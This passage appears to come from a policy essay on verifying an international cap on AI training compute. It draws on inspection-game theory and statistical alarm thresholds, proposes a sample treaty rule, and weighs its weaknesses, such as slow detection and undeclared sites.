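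A one-sided burden of proof would require each party to show that it is below the limit. In the annual example, a party would need a reading below 83.5, and to pass 95% of the time it would have to keep its true use to 67. If it gave inspectors enough access to reduce σ to 3, it could use 90, which would be a strong reason to cooperate. The same rule would also have put pressure on Moscow to release the weight of the SS-13. But an innocent government may have military work it cannot show to foreigners, and no government can easily prove that it has no undeclared chips.

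Inspectors who can make only a few visits can make them unpredictable. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive inspection games*, analyses an inspector who has a fixed number of inspections, fewer than the number of periods to cover. If the inspector commits to a suitable random schedule, the inspected party complies as long as inspections remain. Once that party has seen the last inspection of the year, however, it is free to exceed the limit until inspections resume. An earlier version, *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), says that the model suits situations in which a violator faces much tighter surveillance once it is known.

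Inspectors could avoid running out of visits by deciding at random each month whether to visit, regardless of what happened in earlier months. If the chance of a visit were 25% each month, they would visit at least once during a three-month violation 58% of the time. They would also go a whole year without visiting about 3% of the time, and a violation lasting a few days could easily fall between visits.

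Keeping the alarm level secret could also prevent parties from aiming just below it. But Avenhaus and colleagues count the inspector's announcement of its strategy among the central ideas of inspection games, and in Avenhaus and Okada's model the announcement is what produces compliance. A secret level could also leak, or parties could infer it from past alarms. An accused party could claim that the inspectors had changed the level after seeing its reading.

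Publishing the alarm line helps a cheating party less than one might expect, because measurement error will still set off the alarm almost half the time if the party aims just below the line. The danger is much greater when a party sees the reading before the inspectors do and can choose what to submit, as AI developers can with their estimates in the EU. It seems best to publish the alarm line, keep the inspection dates secret and let inspectors take the readings themselves.

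### A sample rule for a compute cap

A treaty could combine these elements roughly as follows, again assuming that runs become dangerous at 10²⁵ FLOP and that σ is 15% of the cap:

1. No training run may exceed 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers declare large runs before they start, with the planned total, the chips and the dates.
2. Inspectors estimate the total while the run is in progress. They ask for an explanation if they project that it will exceed 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, one σ above the cap. If the projection exceeds 8.35 × 10²⁴, the developer pauses the run until they have inspected it with an independent method.
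3. Each country also has an annual allowance of 100 units for all its training. Inspectors apply Page's test with a K of 4 and an H of 30, and a yearly alarm at 130.9 for sudden large excesses. Either alarm leads to an inspection.
4. Governments impose a penalty only if the inspection confirms the excess, and the penalty grows with its size. The confirmed excess also comes off the next allowance, but unused allowance does not carry over.
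5. Inspectors recalibrate every year and publish random and systematic errors separately. They keep the systematic part of the annual error to a σ of 3 units.
6. Every month, each declared site has a 25% chance of an unannounced inspection.

The fifth item has a large effect on detection. If the total σ stays at 10 and the systematic part is 3 units, a test on the nine-year total catches a party at 108 in 57% of cases instead of 28%.

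The rule's first weakness is that nobody can yet measure a run this accurately when the operator wants to mislead them. An error of 15% is reasonable for an honest developer with good records. With only a power meter, β, the share of capacity that could go undeclared, would be about 1. The rule also does nothing about sites that inspectors have not found.

The guard band would also offer less protection as training methods improve. If they improve threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, then in a little over four months a run at the legal cap would match a run that is dangerous today. The parties would have to lower the cap regularly or start with a much larger margin.

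The most serious weakness of Page's test is that it is slow. It takes about seven and a half years on average to catch the party at 108, but 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation can perform 10²⁵ operations in 29 days. More frequent readings within one run would not solve this, because an error in the assumed utilisation repeats in every reading. The test can therefore protect an annual allowance but not the cap on a single run.

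The single-run cap depends on stopping a run before it finishes, because the developer can copy a finished model, and deducting the excess from next year's allowance does not remove the model. If inspectors waited for their running estimate to reach 8.35 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the estimate was accurate, those 10,000 chips would pass the dangerous level less than five days later. With 100,000 chips, inspectors would have about 12 hours. The sample rule therefore uses the projected total, although a developer can exceed the projection by speeding up near the end.
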